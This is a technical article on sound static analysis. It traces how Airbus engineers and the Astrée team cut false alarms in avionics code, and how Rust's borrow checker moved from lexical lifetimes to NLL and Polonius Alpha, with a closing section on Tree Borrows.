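Several alarms pointed to SYNC, a hand-written macro that the generated code uses again and again. It moves an output gradually from one signal to another. Let u be the signal it is moving to and y its output. When the switch flips, the code stores the gap g = u − y and sets a countdown k to 17. On each later tick it lowers k by 1, until k is 0, and computes

y = u − g·k/17.

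The output therefore starts close to its old value and arrives at u when k reaches 0.

Astrée's interval for the output was far too wide. In one place, for an input between about −4,967 and 6,738, Astrée computed an output range of −1,000,000 to 1,418,510, which is roughly 200 times as wide. This output then went into another SYNC, where Astrée found no finite bound and warned of a floating-point overflow.

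Yet a finite bound exists, and plain intervals can express it. Suppose |u| ≤ M and |y| ≤ Y. Then |g| ≤ M + Y. The countdown is at most 16 when the code uses it, so the size of the next output is at most

M + (16/17)(M + Y),

which stays within Y whenever Y ≥ 33M. Even if u can reach 1.42 million, the bound is only about 47 million, and overflow begins around 3.4 × 10³⁸.

The engineers wrote several small programs around SYNC and became convinced that the macro was the cause, but no existing option helped. They sent an example to the Astrée team, who found that the analyzer was widening too often. The gap and the output depend on each other, so a jump in one bound pushes up the other, as in the earlier example of delayed widening. The team delivered a new version with an option to widen interval bounds less often. Halving the frequency removed every SYNC alarm, and the total fell to 327.

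### From 327 alarms to 11

Many of the remaining alarms came from G_P, a function that interpolates between neighboring entries of a table. Its last line divides by C2[G2] − C2[R3], where C2 is a table of constants and G2 is always R3 + 1. In the case the engineers extracted, each entry of C2 exceeds the one before it by more than 1, so the divisor can't be 0.

Astrée lost this fact because it handled all values of R3 at once. Suppose the table contains 0, 10, 30 and 60, and R3 can be 0, 1 or 2. Then C2[R3] lies in [0, 30] and C2[G2] lies in [10, 60]. Interval subtraction gives [−20, 60], which contains 0. An octagon can record that G2 − R3 = 1, but that equation doesn't relate the contents of the two table entries.

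The engineers solved this with partitioning. They inserted one directive after the last point where G_P changes R3 and another after the last point where it reads R3. Between the two directives, Astrée analyzes the code separately for each value of R3. In the small table, the divisor is then exactly 10, 20 or 30.

On the full program, this removed all the alarms inside G_P and many more in code that used its results. Two directives in one function cleared 316 alarms and left 11, and the engineers needed no help from the tool's developers.

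### Real errors among the last 11

One of the 11 alarms was for a real error, a possible division by zero in a macro that reads two hardware registers. If either register holds less than 25, the macro returns a fixed value. Otherwise it divides 460,800 by the sum of the two, which should be at least 50. But both registers are *volatile*, which means that the hardware can change them at any moment, and the code reads them again for the division. By then, both may have dropped to 0. Copying each register into an ordinary variable before the test, and using only the copies, would remove the error.

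*Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, a companion paper by Souyris and Delmas on the same program, describes another real alarm. The code adds the hexadecimal constants 0x80000000 and 0x38343031 and stores the sum in a signed 32-bit integer. Under the rules of C, the first constant is unsigned, so the sum is 3,090,427,953, which is too large for that integer. Most compilers produce the number the programmer probably wanted, but the C standard doesn't guarantee it. Writing the first constant as (−2147483647 − 1) solves the problem.

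Delmas and Souyris conclude that a non-expert user from industry reduced the alarms to zero, while the companion paper says that the *false* alarms went to zero. The claims differ slightly because sound tuning can't remove a real alarm. Removing one requires somebody to correct the program or establish that its inputs are more limited than the analysis assumed. Neither paper goes through all 11 alarms, so it is unclear how many were false.

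### Why every alarm needs an answer

The engineers couldn't accept a few leftover alarms as harmless, because an unresolved alarm can hide others. Delmas and Souyris give an example with an array t of four elements, an index i between 0 and 10, and a variable x equal to 1. The program sets t[i] to 0 and then computes 1/x. Astrée raises an alarm about the array access but none about the division. But if i is greater than 3, the assignment writes outside the array and may overwrite x with 0, which makes the division fail.

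Astrée raises no alarm for the division because it analyzes only the executions in which the array access was valid. Nobody can predict what a C program does after writing to the wrong place in memory, so there is nothing useful to analyze. For errors with a predictable result, such as integer overflow on a known machine, Astrée continues the analysis with the erroneous value, as Kästner, Wilhelm and colleagues (2010) explain in *Astrée: Proving the Absence of Runtime Errors*.

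A line without an alarm is therefore proven safe only if the alarms before it are false. If someone wrongly dismisses one of those alarms, the proof for the code after it may fail too. Souyris and Delmas add that examining alarms by hand is slow and error-prone, so they prefer a new run that no longer raises the alarm.

### A program at the edge of the family

The engineers also tried Astrée on a program that reformats messages between input and output media. The program does little floating-point arithmetic, but it handles many structured data types, and constant tables determine which parts of it run. Astrée still raised few false alarms, but one of them could not be removed with user directives alone.

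The program has a table of 52 message groups. Each entry selects a stretch of a longer list by giving its starting position and item count. A loop reads that stretch and converts each item to a function number between 0 and 66. The list has room for 8,192 items, but only positions 0 to 1,118 hold real data. The rest contain the filler value 4,294,967,295.

Astrée computed that the start lies between 0 and 1,117 and the count between 2 and 342. Taken separately, these ranges allow the loop to read up to position 1,117 + 341 = 1,458, well into the filler, so Astrée warned that a function number might be out of range. But no group has both a late start and a high count. For every group, start + count is at most 1,119, so the loop never reads past position 1,118.

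An octagon can store this relation. Astrée had instead computed start + count ≤ 1,459, because it merged the 52 groups before adding. When the engineers set it to partition on the group number, it computed the correct limit of 1,119, but the alarm remained.

To clear the alarm, the analyzer must use the octagon's limit on start + count to derive an interval for the position the loop reads. No option let the user improve this step. The Astrée team made what Delmas and Souyris call a slight improvement to how the octagon and interval domains exchange information, and the alarm disappeared.

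### Hints and assumptions

Users could adjust Astrée through 148 command-line parameters and 32 directives, according to *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation* by Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues. Most affect only precision and running time, but some change the proof's assumptions.

| What the user supplies | What Astrée does with it | Effect of a mistake |
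|---|---|---|
| Partitioning, loop unrolling, octagon packs, widening settings | analyzes the chosen code in a different way | a slower run or more false alarms |
| An assertion | tries to prove it | an alarm |
| A "known fact" | assumes it | possibly a missed error |
| Input ranges, maximum running time | assumes them | possibly a missed error |

The partitioning of G_P is a hint. Its cases together cover every possible value of R3, so even a poor choice of variable cannot make the analysis miss a real execution. The range given for the sine function, however, is an assumption. It is safe because sine always lies in [−1, 1], but Astrée would also have accepted [−0.5, 0.5]. It rejects a known fact only if it can prove that the stated condition is always false.

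Kästner and colleagues give an example of an assumption that can go out of date. A program reads the position of a switch and stores it in a signed one-byte variable. Astrée warns that the number may not fit. The user knows that the switch has eight positions and declares the range [0, 7], which correctly removes the alarm. If a later design has 200 positions and nobody updates the declaration, position 199 won't fit in the variable, but Astrée will raise no alarm.

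Astrée therefore lists every such assumption in its report, so that engineers can recheck the list when the program or its environment changes. Bertrane and colleagues urge the greatest care in reviewing it, because the results hold only for executions that satisfy the assumptions.

### Concurrent software

Flight-control programs run their tasks in a fixed order. Other aircraft software, such as cockpit displays, consists of several *threads*, which share memory and can interrupt one another at almost any point. The original Astrée wasn't sound for such programs. In December 2011, École Normale Supérieure and Airbus began a four-year project to extend it, with €517,939 from ANR, the French national research agency. In ANR's summary, *Static Analysis of Embedded Asynchronous Real-Time Software*, the project's Airbus coordinator gives the aim as zero false alarms.

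The extended analyzer, AstréeA, can't examine every order in which the threads might run because there are too many. It first analyzes each thread as if it ran alone and records the values the thread writes to shared variables. It then analyzes each thread again, taking into account the values the other threads may have written. This can reveal new behavior that writes new values, so AstréeA repeats the process until a round adds no new values.

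*Taking Static Analysis to the Next Level* (Miné, Mauborgne and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a shared counter x that starts at 0. One thread adds 1 to x and resets it to 100 if it has passed 100. The other subtracts 1 if x is positive. A lock lets only one thread use x at a time. In the first round of the analysis, the adding thread writes values from 1 to 101, and the subtracting thread writes nothing because it reads only 0. The adding thread resets 101 to 100 before releasing the lock, so in the next round the subtracting thread can read values from 1 to 100 and writes 0 to 99. Another round adds no values, and x lies in [0, 100] whenever the lock is free.

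The main test case in *Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis* (Miné and Delmas, 2015) was a cockpit application with 15 threads. Bertrane and colleagues had analyzed what appears to be the same application with an early prototype. The two papers give different sizes for it, partly because the code was prepared differently for each. Miné and Delmas also analyzed two versions of a similar application for a different aircraft.

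| Program | Lines of C | Alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First application, early prototype | 1.6 million | about 12,000 | 50 h |
| First application, 2015 | 2.1 million | 1,095 | 24 h |
| Second application, older version | 1.9 million | 8,573 | 154 h |
| Second application, newer version | 2.2 million | 10,735 | 160 h |

Much of the improvement on the first application came from new abstractions of the kind that had worked for Astrée. For example, AstréeA raised false alarms on a macro that measures elapsed time by subtracting an earlier reading of a shared clock from the current one. The designers eliminated these alarms by adding a domain that records which variables other threads can only increase.

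Other improvements relied on how the operating system schedules threads. Miné, in *AstréeA*, describes abstractions that use two scheduling rules: only one processor core runs the threads, and a thread can't interrupt a higher-priority thread unless that thread is waiting. The applications depend on these rules to work correctly, but a proof that uses them would not carry over to a computer that runs several threads at once.

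Users had to do far more work than in the 2007 study. The first application contains 2,302 directives, 2,183 of them in its 100,000 hand-written lines, or about one for every 46 lines. AstréeA also needed a 3,900-line model of the operating system that describes the effects of 66 system calls. The analysis is sound only if this model includes everything the real system can do. Miné and Delmas point out that the model is short compared with the application, and that engineers can read it and reuse it in other projects.

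The second application tests how well this work transfers. Engineers analyzed both versions in an industrial setting, and the one who handled the newer version had never used AstréeA before. They adapted about 8% of the operating-system model and reused many directives. About a fifth of the hand-written code was the same as in the first application, but they still ended with eight to ten times as many alarms. Miné and Delmas attribute the difference to the greater effort put into specializing the analyzer for the first application.

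For software of this kind, which is less critical than flight control, Miné and Delmas consider a more modest goal of one alarm per 500 hand-written lines and one per 10,000 generated lines acceptable. They describe this goal as almost reached, which is fair for the first application, where about one hand-written line in 125 and one generated line in 5,000 had an alarm. The older version of the second application was not close to the goal, with alarms on one hand-written line in 32 and one generated line in about 480.

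Complicated handling of text and pointers also caused most of the 865 alarms that remained after tuning in a 32,000-line part of a maintenance program. Hand-written code handles them in many different ways, and the family of programs that Astrée was designed for contains very little hand-written code.

### Astrée as a commercial product

AbsInt, a German company, has developed and sold Astrée since 2009 and added analysis of concurrent programs to the commercial version. According to Miné and Delmas, by 2015 Airbus was using Astrée on flight-critical control programs of up to 650,000 lines. Airbus also planned to cite the results instead of some manual source code reviews when seeking certification.

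Results from car software were more mixed. Miné and colleagues report on three industrial projects:

- The smallest had 177,576 lines, and Astrée raised alarms at 698 places. Six of these were data races, in which two threads use the same variable without coordinating, and all six were real.
- In a project of 358,335 lines, Astrée gave 1,796 alarms about ordinary run-time errors and 15,967 about concurrency.
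- The largest, with over 1.6 million lines, had 1,743 and 5,759. The analysis reached only 46% of its code, partly because some of the application was missing.

The two larger projects often coordinated their threads by switching interrupts off and on, which Astrée couldn't yet analyze precisely. Miné and colleagues therefore expected many of the data-race alarms to disappear once Astrée could.

AbsInt publishes major new versions twice a year, and its 2025 notes show that it still removes false alarms in much the same way as before. *Astrée and RuleChecker Release 25.04* lists a new rule for expressions a/(a + e) with a and e positive. If both lie in [1, 10], interval arithmetic gives [0.05, 5] for the quotient, although it can never exceed 1. Astrée now limits the result to [0, 1]. The octagon domain also exchanges information better with a domain for symbolic expressions, and Astrée now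 ignores threads that the program never starts.

Users can now also supply widening thresholds for particular variables and partition by the memory block a pointer refers to. Reports still list assumptions under the heading "semantic hypotheses", but the C++ version's list no longer includes directives that only group Boolean variables, so reviewers have less to check.

The same release extended Astrée to C++23, apart from a few features, but AbsInt warns that heavy use of C++'s more abstract features may lead to unsatisfactory running times and results. It recommends a simpler rule checker for less critical code.

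### The cost in expert time

Bertrane and colleagues report that after three years on Astrée and its first family of programs, the designers took about one more year to handle a second family of flight-control software, because they could reuse many domains. Adapting Astrée to spacecraft software took from 2006 to 2008. The program had only 14,000 lines, but it computed rotations with quaternions (a four-number notation), so the designers had to add new domains. Astrée then analyzed it in under an hour with no false alarms.

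Delmas and Souyris don't say how many hours their own work took, but their companion paper describes the skills it required. The engineers were used to reading code, and they had to learn enough about abstract interpretation to understand why an alarm had appeared. They gave Astrée a few clues for finding the program's invariants and didn't have to write the invariants themselves.

Success at Airbus also depended on Astrée's developers. The engineers could partition G_P themselves, but they needed a new version of Astrée for SYNC and another for the message program. Delmas and Souyris conclude that a specialized analyzer requires a one-to-one relationship between supplier and customer. The customer has to reveal how its programs are built and run, what they compute and how large they are, and provide typical examples. The supplier has to be ready to improve the analyzer when its settings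 are not enough, because any change to a program may bring back more false alarms than engineers can handle.

Kästner and colleagues, several of whom worked for AbsInt, are more optimistic. In their experience, users rarely have to change the settings as a program evolves. The two views are compatible if most changes repeat constructions that the analyzer already handles well, as they tend to in generated control code. Newer versions also have settings that let users handle some problems that once required the supplier, such as choosing widening thresholds.

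The results on concurrent programs support the Airbus view. An engineer with no experience of AstréeA analyzed 2.2 million lines with it, but over 10,000 alarms remained. Miné and Delmas's plans for reducing the alarms include inserting directives, which they consider a job for industrial users, and designing new domains, which they consider a job for researchers.

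## Rust's borrow checker learns to accept more correct programs, 2015–2026

The designers of Rust, a programming language whose first stable version appeared in 2015, needed a sound analyzer for programs that anybody might write, whereas Astrée's designers could study one company's flight-control code for years. Rust's analyzer, the *borrow checker*, is part of the compiler and looks for misuse of memory, such as reading memory that the program has already freed. If it can't rule out an error, the compiler rejects the program rather than listing an alarm to examine later, so a false alarm means that correct code is rejected.

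Programmers can usually get around a false rejection by rewriting their code, which wasn't an option for the Airbus software. But the rewritten code may be clumsier or slower. Since 2015 the Rust team has replaced the borrow checker once and has nearly finished a second major revision, both times to accept correct programs that the existing checker rejected.

### One writer or many readers

In Rust, every value has one *owner*, usually a variable. When execution leaves the block that declares the variable, the program frees the value's memory. Code can *borrow* a value, using it without taking ownership, by creating a reference. A shared reference, written `&x`, only allows reading. A mutable reference, written `&mut x`, also allows writing. At any time, a value can have either one active mutable reference or any number of active shared ones. No reference may outlive the value it points to.

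Growable arrays show why Rust has this rule. Suppose a program holds a reference to the first element of an array and then appends a new element. If the array has no room left, the append copies everything to a larger block of memory and frees the old block, so the reference now points to freed memory. In C++ this program compiles, and it may crash or read garbage. In Rust the append needs a mutable reference to the array, so the checker rejects the program if the older reference is used afterward.

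The checker has to determine each reference's *lifetime*, the stretch of code in which the reference stays in use. The compiler infers most lifetimes. A lifetime that is too short makes the checker unsound, because it would allow a write while the program can still read through the reference. Making the lifetime too long is sound but causes false rejections.

The checker examines one function at a time. When a function calls another, the checker relies on the called function's signature, which gives the input and result types and shows which inputs the result may point into. Astrée, by contrast, analyzes a function again for every call. Rust's method scales to large programs, but programmers must write a small part of the specification themselves.

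### Lifetimes tied to blocks

The first checker derived lifetimes from the nesting of the source text. This worked well for a reference that the program used within a single statement. If the program stored the reference in a variable, however, the lifetime had to last until the end of the variable's block. The following safe program therefore failed to compile:

```rust
let mut scores = vec![3, 1, 2];
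let part = &mut scores[..];
part.sort();
scores.push(4);        // rejected by the first checker
```

Nothing uses `part` after the sort, so the push is safe. But `part` stays in scope until the end of the block, and the first checker treated the borrow as lasting just as long. A programmer could fix this by putting the two middle lines in their own block.

Niko Matsakis opened *RFC 2094*, his 2017 design document for a new checker, with cases like this one. He wrote that people had expected block-based lifetimes to be easy to reason about. In practice, many users were surprised that a borrow continued after its last use.

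### Lifetimes as sets of points

The new design, *non-lexical lifetimes* (NLL), works on the control-flow graph, which has a node for each statement and an arrow from each statement to every statement that can run next. A lifetime becomes a set of points in this graph, and a reference is valid on arrival at each point in its lifetime. The set can have gaps, and it can include one branch of a conditional without the other.

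Here is a short function body, with its points numbered:

```rust
let mut a = 1;
let mut b = 2;
let mut p = &a;        // 1
if ready {             // 2
    println!("{p}");   // 3
    a = 10;            // 4
    p = &b;            // 5
    a = 20;            // 6
}
println!("{p}");       // 7
```

The first checker would have rejected both assignments to `a`, because `p` exists throughout. To see why they are safe, let P be the lifetime in the type of `p`, and let A and B be the lifetimes of the two borrows, `&a` and `&b`.

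The analysis starts with *liveness*. A variable is live at a point if the program may later use the value it holds there. On arrival at points 2, 3, 6 and 7, the program may still print the current value of `p`, so `p` is live. It is dead at points 4 and 5 because line 5 overwrites it before anything reads it. If a variable's type includes a lifetime, that lifetime must contain every point where the variable is live, so P must contain 2, 3, 6 and 7.

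Assignments add further constraints. Line 1 copies a reference with lifetime A into `p`, and the new value is first visible at point 2. *RFC 2094* writes this as

(A : P) @ 2,

which means that A must contain every point of P that execution can reach from point 2 without leaving P. Line 5 similarly gives (B : P) @ 6.

The algorithm starts with empty sets and enlarges them until they satisfy all the constraints. Liveness makes P = {2, 3, 6, 7}. For A, the search starts at 2 and continues to 3 and 7. It does not continue from 3 to 4 because 4 is not in P, so A = {2, 3, 7}. For B, the search starts at 6 and reaches 7, so B = {6, 7}. The sets can only grow, and a function has finitely many points, so the algorithm terminates without the widening that Astrée needs.

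In the next phase, the checker works out which *loans* are in scope at each point. A loan records what the program borrowed, whether the borrow was shared or mutable, and its lifetime. The checker follows the arrows forward from the borrow and drops the loan when it reaches a point outside that lifetime. The loan of `a` begins at line 1, is in scope at points 2, 3 and 7, and ends when the checker reaches point 4.

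Finally, the checker compares each action with the loans in scope. A write conflicts with any loan of the same memory, and a read conflicts only with a mutable loan. Lines 4 and 6 write to `a` while no loan of `a` is in scope, so the program compiles. Swapping lines 3 and 4 would make the program write to `a` just before printing it through `p`. The loan would still be in scope, so the checker would report an error.

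### Why the shorter lifetimes are still sound

Suppose a program creates a reference at one point and uses it at another. For the analysis to be sound, the reference's lifetime must include every point in between, since a conflicting write at any of them could invalidate the reference. If the program uses the reference through the variable that first held it, liveness alone guarantees this.

The program may instead copy the reference into a second variable and use only the copy. The original variable is then dead, so its own liveness adds no more points to its lifetime. The assignment constraint, however, adds the points where the copy is live.

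A program can also borrow through an existing reference. Suppose q is a mutable reference to p, which is a mutable reference to some data, and the program uses q to create a third reference, r, to that data. Even if the program never uses q again, both earlier borrows must last as long as r does. Otherwise the program could change the same memory through both p and r. *RFC 2094* adds constraints to prevent this, and notes that the early Rust compiler had a very similar soundness bug.

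The checker must also account for the cleanup code that Rust runs for each variable at the end of a block. If this cleanup counted as a use of `part` in the sorting example, the borrow would again last until the end of the block. Cleaning up a plain reference does nothing, so the checker ignores it. But a structure with its own destructor may read through the references it contains, so the checker counts its cleanup as a use.

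The design deliberately gives up some precision for infinite loops. Suppose a function uses an interface marked unsafe to lend a variable to another thread, then changes that variable in an infinite loop. The thread's handle has a destructor that waits for the thread to finish, but the function never reaches it. Liveness analysis would therefore find no later use of the loan, and two threads could write to the variable at once. To prevent this, the designers added an imaginary exit to every infinite loop. The checker then treats the destructor as reachable, so it keeps the loan in scope and reports the conflict.

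### What NLL fixed

The sorting example now compiles because the lifetime of `part` ends with the sort. NLL also fixed a common problem with maps, which store values under keys. A program looks up a key, processes the value if it finds one, and inserts a default value if it doesn't. The lookup borrows the map. Only the "found" branch uses the result, but the old lifetime covered both branches, so the compiler rejected the insertion. Under NLL the lifetime ends after the processing step and excludes the other branch, so the program may change the map in either place.

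Another fix concerns loops that walk along a linked list. Such a loop borrows the value in the current node and then points a variable `list` at the next node. The first checker treated this assignment as a change to borrowed data, but `list` is only a reference, so pointing it elsewhere leaves the old node untouched. NLL allows the assignment and then drops the loans made through the old value of `list`, because nothing has been borrowed through the new value yet. If `list` owned the node directly, the assignment would destroy the borrowed value, so NLL still rejects that case.

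Nested calls such as `vec.push(vec.len())` needed a separate proposal. The call first takes a mutable reference to `vec` for the push and then reads its length, which looks like a conflict. The solution was to delay the start of the mutable borrow until the push begins, after the program has read the length.

Some false rejections come from function signatures, so analyzing function bodies more precisely can't remove them. Suppose one method returns a reference to field `a` of an object, and another changes field `b`. It is safe to call the second method while that reference is in use, but each signature covers the whole object, so the checker has to assume that the methods may touch the same field. *RFC 2094* leaves this problem open and suggests reorganizing the code to make the separation visible.

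The RFC also changed how the compiler explains a rejection. Error messages used to point to the borrow and the conflicting action. They now also point to the later use that keeps the borrow alive, which is often what the programmer needs to move or remove. This automates a small version of the backward tracing that Airbus engineers had to do by hand.

### A more precise checker that also caught more errors

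Rust 1.31 introduced non-lexical lifetimes (NLL) in December 2018 for programs using the 2018 *edition*, a newer, opt-in set of language rules. In July 2019, Rust 1.36 extended NLL to programs using the older edition.

Besides relaxing the rules, NLL rejected unsafe programs that the first checker had accepted because of bugs. One bug, reported in 2015 as Rust compiler issue 27282, involved the `match` statement, which compares a value with a series of patterns in order. A pattern can have a *guard*, an additional condition that runs as ordinary code.

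Suppose the value is an optional reference that is present. The pattern for "absent" fails, so the program moves on to a pattern whose guard removes the reference and then returns false. Next, the program tries the pattern for "present". It has already ruled out "absent" and doesn't check again, so it reads through a reference that no longer exists. The first checker stopped guards from changing the value directly, but it missed a change inside a closure, a small function that the guard defines and calls on the spot.

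Programs that relied on such bugs had been compiling for years. To avoid breaking them all at once, the Rust team introduced a *migration mode*. When NLL found an error, the compiler also ran the old checker. If the old checker accepted the program, the compiler printed a warning instead of an error. These warnings became errors in Rust 1.39 for the 2018 edition and in Rust 1.40 for the 2015 edition, both released in late 2019. After that, the migration mode remained only to provide better error messages, and the team removed it in 2022 (Huey 2026, *Enabling the next iteration of the borrow checker on nightly*).

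The NLL redesign helped with both precision and soundness. The old checker worked on Rust's source syntax, which has many constructs and many ways to combine them. NLL works on an internal form of the program, in which guards, closures and destructors become sequences of a few simple kinds of statement. This leaves fewer special cases for the checker's developers to overlook.

### A borrow that only one branch returns

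NLL still rejected a kind of program that many people want to write. This function returns a stored page from a cache, and creates an empty page if there is none:

```rust
fn page<'r>(cache: &'r mut HashMap<u32, String>, id: u32)
    -> &'r mut String
{
    if let Some(found) = cache.get_mut(&id) {
        return found;
    }
    cache.insert(id, String::new());   // rejected by NLL
    cache.get_mut(&id).unwrap()
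}
```

The function is safe. It returns immediately if the lookup succeeds, and if the lookup fails, no reference into the cache exists for the insertion to invalidate.

The lifetime `'r` in the signature extends into the caller, which may use the returned page after the function ends, so `'r` covers the entire function body. Because the function returns `found`, the borrow behind it has to last for all of `'r`. NLL therefore keeps the loan in scope at the insertion too, although execution gets there only if the lookup found nothing.

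The original design would have accepted this function. Its constraints each have a location, the "@ 2" in the worked example, so a constraint from the point where the function returns `found` has no effect on the other branch. But the Rust team left this case out of the version it released. Rakic and Matsakis (2023) explain in *Polonius update* that the existing checker computes a single set of relations between lifetimes for the whole function.

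The worked example still compiles without the locations. The constraint on A then applies everywhere, so A grows to {2, 3, 6, 7} and includes the assignment at line 6. But A doesn't contain point 4, so the loan ends there and can't come back into scope at 6. The cache function has no such gap between the lookup and the insertion.

Programmers can avoid the problem by checking whether the cache contains the key and borrowing only if it does. This workaround searches the map twice, which makes the program slower. Rust's maps also offer an `entry` operation that finds or creates a value in one search. *RFC 2094* cites this limitation of the checker as one reason for adding `entry`. Other data structures may have no such operation.

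The same weakness affects *lending iterators*, which produce items one at a time, each borrowed from the iterator. A filter for such an iterator fetches an item, returns it if it meets some condition, and otherwise fetches the next one. Because the filter may return the item, NLL keeps the borrow in scope even after the filter has rejected the item, so the next fetch conflicts with that borrow.

### Polonius: recording where a borrow can flow

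Work on Polonius, a more precise checker, began in 2018. Polonius treats a lifetime as a set of loans, meaning all the borrows that a reference might have come from, whereas NLL treats it as a set of points in the program.

That change alone doesn't make the analysis more precise. The gain comes from computing the relations between these sets separately at each point. A blog post titled *Polonius Alpha* illustrates the difference with an example by Matsakis, which in slightly shorter form is:

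```rust
let mut p = &x;        // 1
let q = &y;            // 2
if ready {             // 3
    p = q;             // 4
} else {
    y += 1;            // 5, rejected by NLL
}
println!("{p}");       // 6
```

On the `else` branch, `p` points to `x` and nothing uses `q` again, so changing `y` is safe. NLL records that the loan of `y` can flow from `q` into `p`, but not that this happens only at line 4. Since `p` is live on both branches, NLL treats the loan as live on both.

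The first version of Polonius was a set of logical rules written in Datalog, a database query language. It passed NLL's tests and accepted safe programs that NLL rejected. But it was generally slower than NLL, and Huey writes that on some programs it was so much slower that the team couldn't consider using it. Several attempts to speed it up failed. The Rust Project's *Stabilizable Polonius support on nightly* attributes the slowness to the amount of data the rules had to generate to track everything at every point.

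In 2023 Rakic and Matsakis proposed building Polonius into the existing checker in stages. The first stage would switch to sets of loans but keep a single set of relations per function. They expected this stage to report the same errors as NLL, and their prototype passed the compiler's test suite of more than 15,000 tests. A later stage would keep separate relations for each point in the function. They hoped to finish in time for the 2024 edition of Rust, but the work took longer.

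The version now close to release, Polonius Alpha, is less ambitious than the Datalog version. It builds a graph with a node for each pair of a lifetime and a program point, and connects the nodes in two ways:

- Where an assignment lets a loan flow from one lifetime to another, an edge connects the two lifetimes at that point only.
- Where execution can pass from one point to the next, an edge connects a lifetime to itself at the next point, provided that the lifetime is live there.

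A loan is live at a point if a path through this graph leads from where the loan begins to a lifetime that is live at that point.

In the example, let P and Q be the lifetimes of `p` and `q`. The loan of `y` begins in Q at point 3. Line 4 reads `q`, so Q is live at 4 and there is an edge from Q at 3 to Q at 4. Q is not live at 5, so no edge leads there. At 4, the assignment connects Q to P, and P is live at 6. The loan of `y` is therefore live at 3, 4 and 6 but not at 5, so the checker accepts the change to `y`.

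The cache function compiles for the same reason. The loan from the lookup flows into `'r` only where the function returns `found`, and execution never reaches the insertion from there. Polonius Alpha also accepts the filter for lending iterators. Huey gives a smaller example, a function that borrows `b` from its argument `a`, then returns `b` on one branch and `a` on the other.

The later steps of Polonius Alpha, which determine the loans in scope and check for conflicts, are the same as in NLL. NLL had lost precision because of a single design decision, which the Rust team could correct without changing the rest of the checker. Like partitioning in Astrée, Polonius Alpha keeps facts about separate paths apart, but it does so for every function without a directive from the user.

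### The cost, and what remains rejected

The more precise analysis always does at least as much work as NLL. In its 2026 plan, *Stabilize and model Polonius Alpha*, the Rust Project was willing to accept compile times 10 to 20% longer. By contrast, the filter domains had made Astrée both more precise and faster.

To measure the effect on compile time, the team compiled the 10,000 most-downloaded *crates*, as Rust's packages are called, timing each one without its dependencies. Huey reports relatively few significant slowdowns, most of them small. The team counted a slowdown of at least 1% as significant, with an adjusted threshold for crates that compile in under 30 seconds. Outside the 10,000, the team looked mainly at crates with unusually many borrows, and the worst affected took two to three times as long to compile. The slowdown seems well within the limit for most users, but a few will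 notice it.

The following table compares the three checkers on safe programs.

| Safe program | First checker | NLL | Polonius Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts an array through a stored reference, then extends it | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Looks up a map entry and uses it on one branch only | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Looks up a map entry and returns it on one branch only | rejects | rejects | accepts |
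| Moves along a list on every round of a loop | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Moves along a list on some rounds only | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The program in the last row looks like this:

```rust
while let Some(node) = p {
    if advance() {
        p = &mut node.next;
    }
}
```

Each iteration borrows the current node through `p`, and the program is safe whether `advance()` returns true or false. If it returns false, nothing uses `node` any longer, so the next iteration can borrow through `p` again. If it returns true, `p` now points to a new place, and the old borrow doesn't restrict it there.

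Polonius Alpha rejects the program because it checks separately whether a live reference may still depend on the loan and whether the program has overwritten the borrowed pointer. Where the two paths meet, it treats the loan as live because of the path on which `p` moved, and the pointer as not overwritten because of the path on which `p` stayed put. No single execution combines these two facts. The same kind of error arose when interval arithmetic paired −2 with 2 in computing x\*x.

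The Datalog version could handle such cases because it tracked both facts together. The Rust Project lists other examples that Polonius Alpha rejects. One is a function that uses a loop to remove the last node of a list, although the checker accepts a recursive version. The team expects programmers to meet these cases less often than the ones it has fixed. Huey reports that the team has no concrete plans to add precision after the release, because other work has priority. Like Astrée's designers, the team stopped refining the analyzer once it handled the programs that mattered most to its users, but Rust has many more users and their programs vary far more.

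### From nightly builds to a stable release

New Rust features first appear in *nightly* builds, which the project publishes for testing. Polonius Alpha became available there as an option in August 2025, and in August 2026 the team turned it on there by default so that many more people would try it. Huey asks users to report slow compilation, confusing error messages and any unsoundness in the new analysis.

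A checker that accepts more programs may become unsound by accepting an incorrect one. The 2026 plan still listed one known soundness problem, involving functions that hide the exact type of their result. By August the team knew of no remaining soundness problems in the part it intended to release. The team is also building a formal model to compare with the compiler's behavior.

The team aimed to make Polonius Alpha part of stable Rust before the end of 2026, but by early December it hadn't appeared in a stable release. In late October, releases.rs' *Rust Versions* listed no open stabilization requests for Polonius. The Rust Blog's *Announcing Rust 1.100.0* (2026), published on November 12, includes no borrow checker changes in its highlights. The newest stable version listed in This Week in Rust (2026) on December 2 was 1.100.1, a follow-up to that release. The next version, 1.101, is due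 on December 24. Until Polonius Alpha is stable, programmers using stable Rust still have to write the cache function with one of the workarounds.

### Unsafe code and Tree Borrows

Some programs can't satisfy any version of the borrow checker. Rust therefore lets programmers mark code as `unsafe` and use raw pointers, which the checker doesn't track. Much of the standard library works this way internally. Programmers have to make sure themselves that such code obeys Rust's rules, so the rules have to be precise.

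The compiler also relies on Rust's borrowing rules to optimize code. If a function receives two mutable references, the compiler may assume that a write through one doesn't change the value behind the other, so the program can reuse a value it has already read instead of reading it again. If unsafe code creates two mutable references to the same memory, this optimization can make the program compute wrong results. A model of borrowing at run time has to define which programs break the rules, so that the compiler may assume all others follow them.

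The earlier model, Stacked Borrows, keeps a stack of permissions for each memory location. A new reference goes on top of the stack, and a write through an older reference removes the newer ones above it. Using a removed reference is an error. The model treats creating a mutable reference as a write, even if the program never writes through that reference. As a result, it rejects a lot of existing unsafe code that seems harmless.

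In *Tree Borrows* (2025), Villani, Hostert and colleagues replace the stack with a tree, in which each reference is a child of the one it came from. A new mutable reference starts out reserved, so other pointers may still read the memory. It becomes exclusive when the program first writes through it. After that, a read of the memory through another pointer makes the reference read-only, and a write to the memory through another pointer makes it unusable.

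Villani and colleagues ran the tests of the 30,000 most widely used crates under both models and found that Tree Borrows rejected 54% fewer test cases than Stacked Borrows. They also proved, with a proof assistant, that most optimizations Stacked Borrows allowed remain correct. The main loss is that the compiler can no longer move a write ahead of the program's first write through a reference, since the reference isn't exclusive before then. In return, it can now swap the order of two reads.

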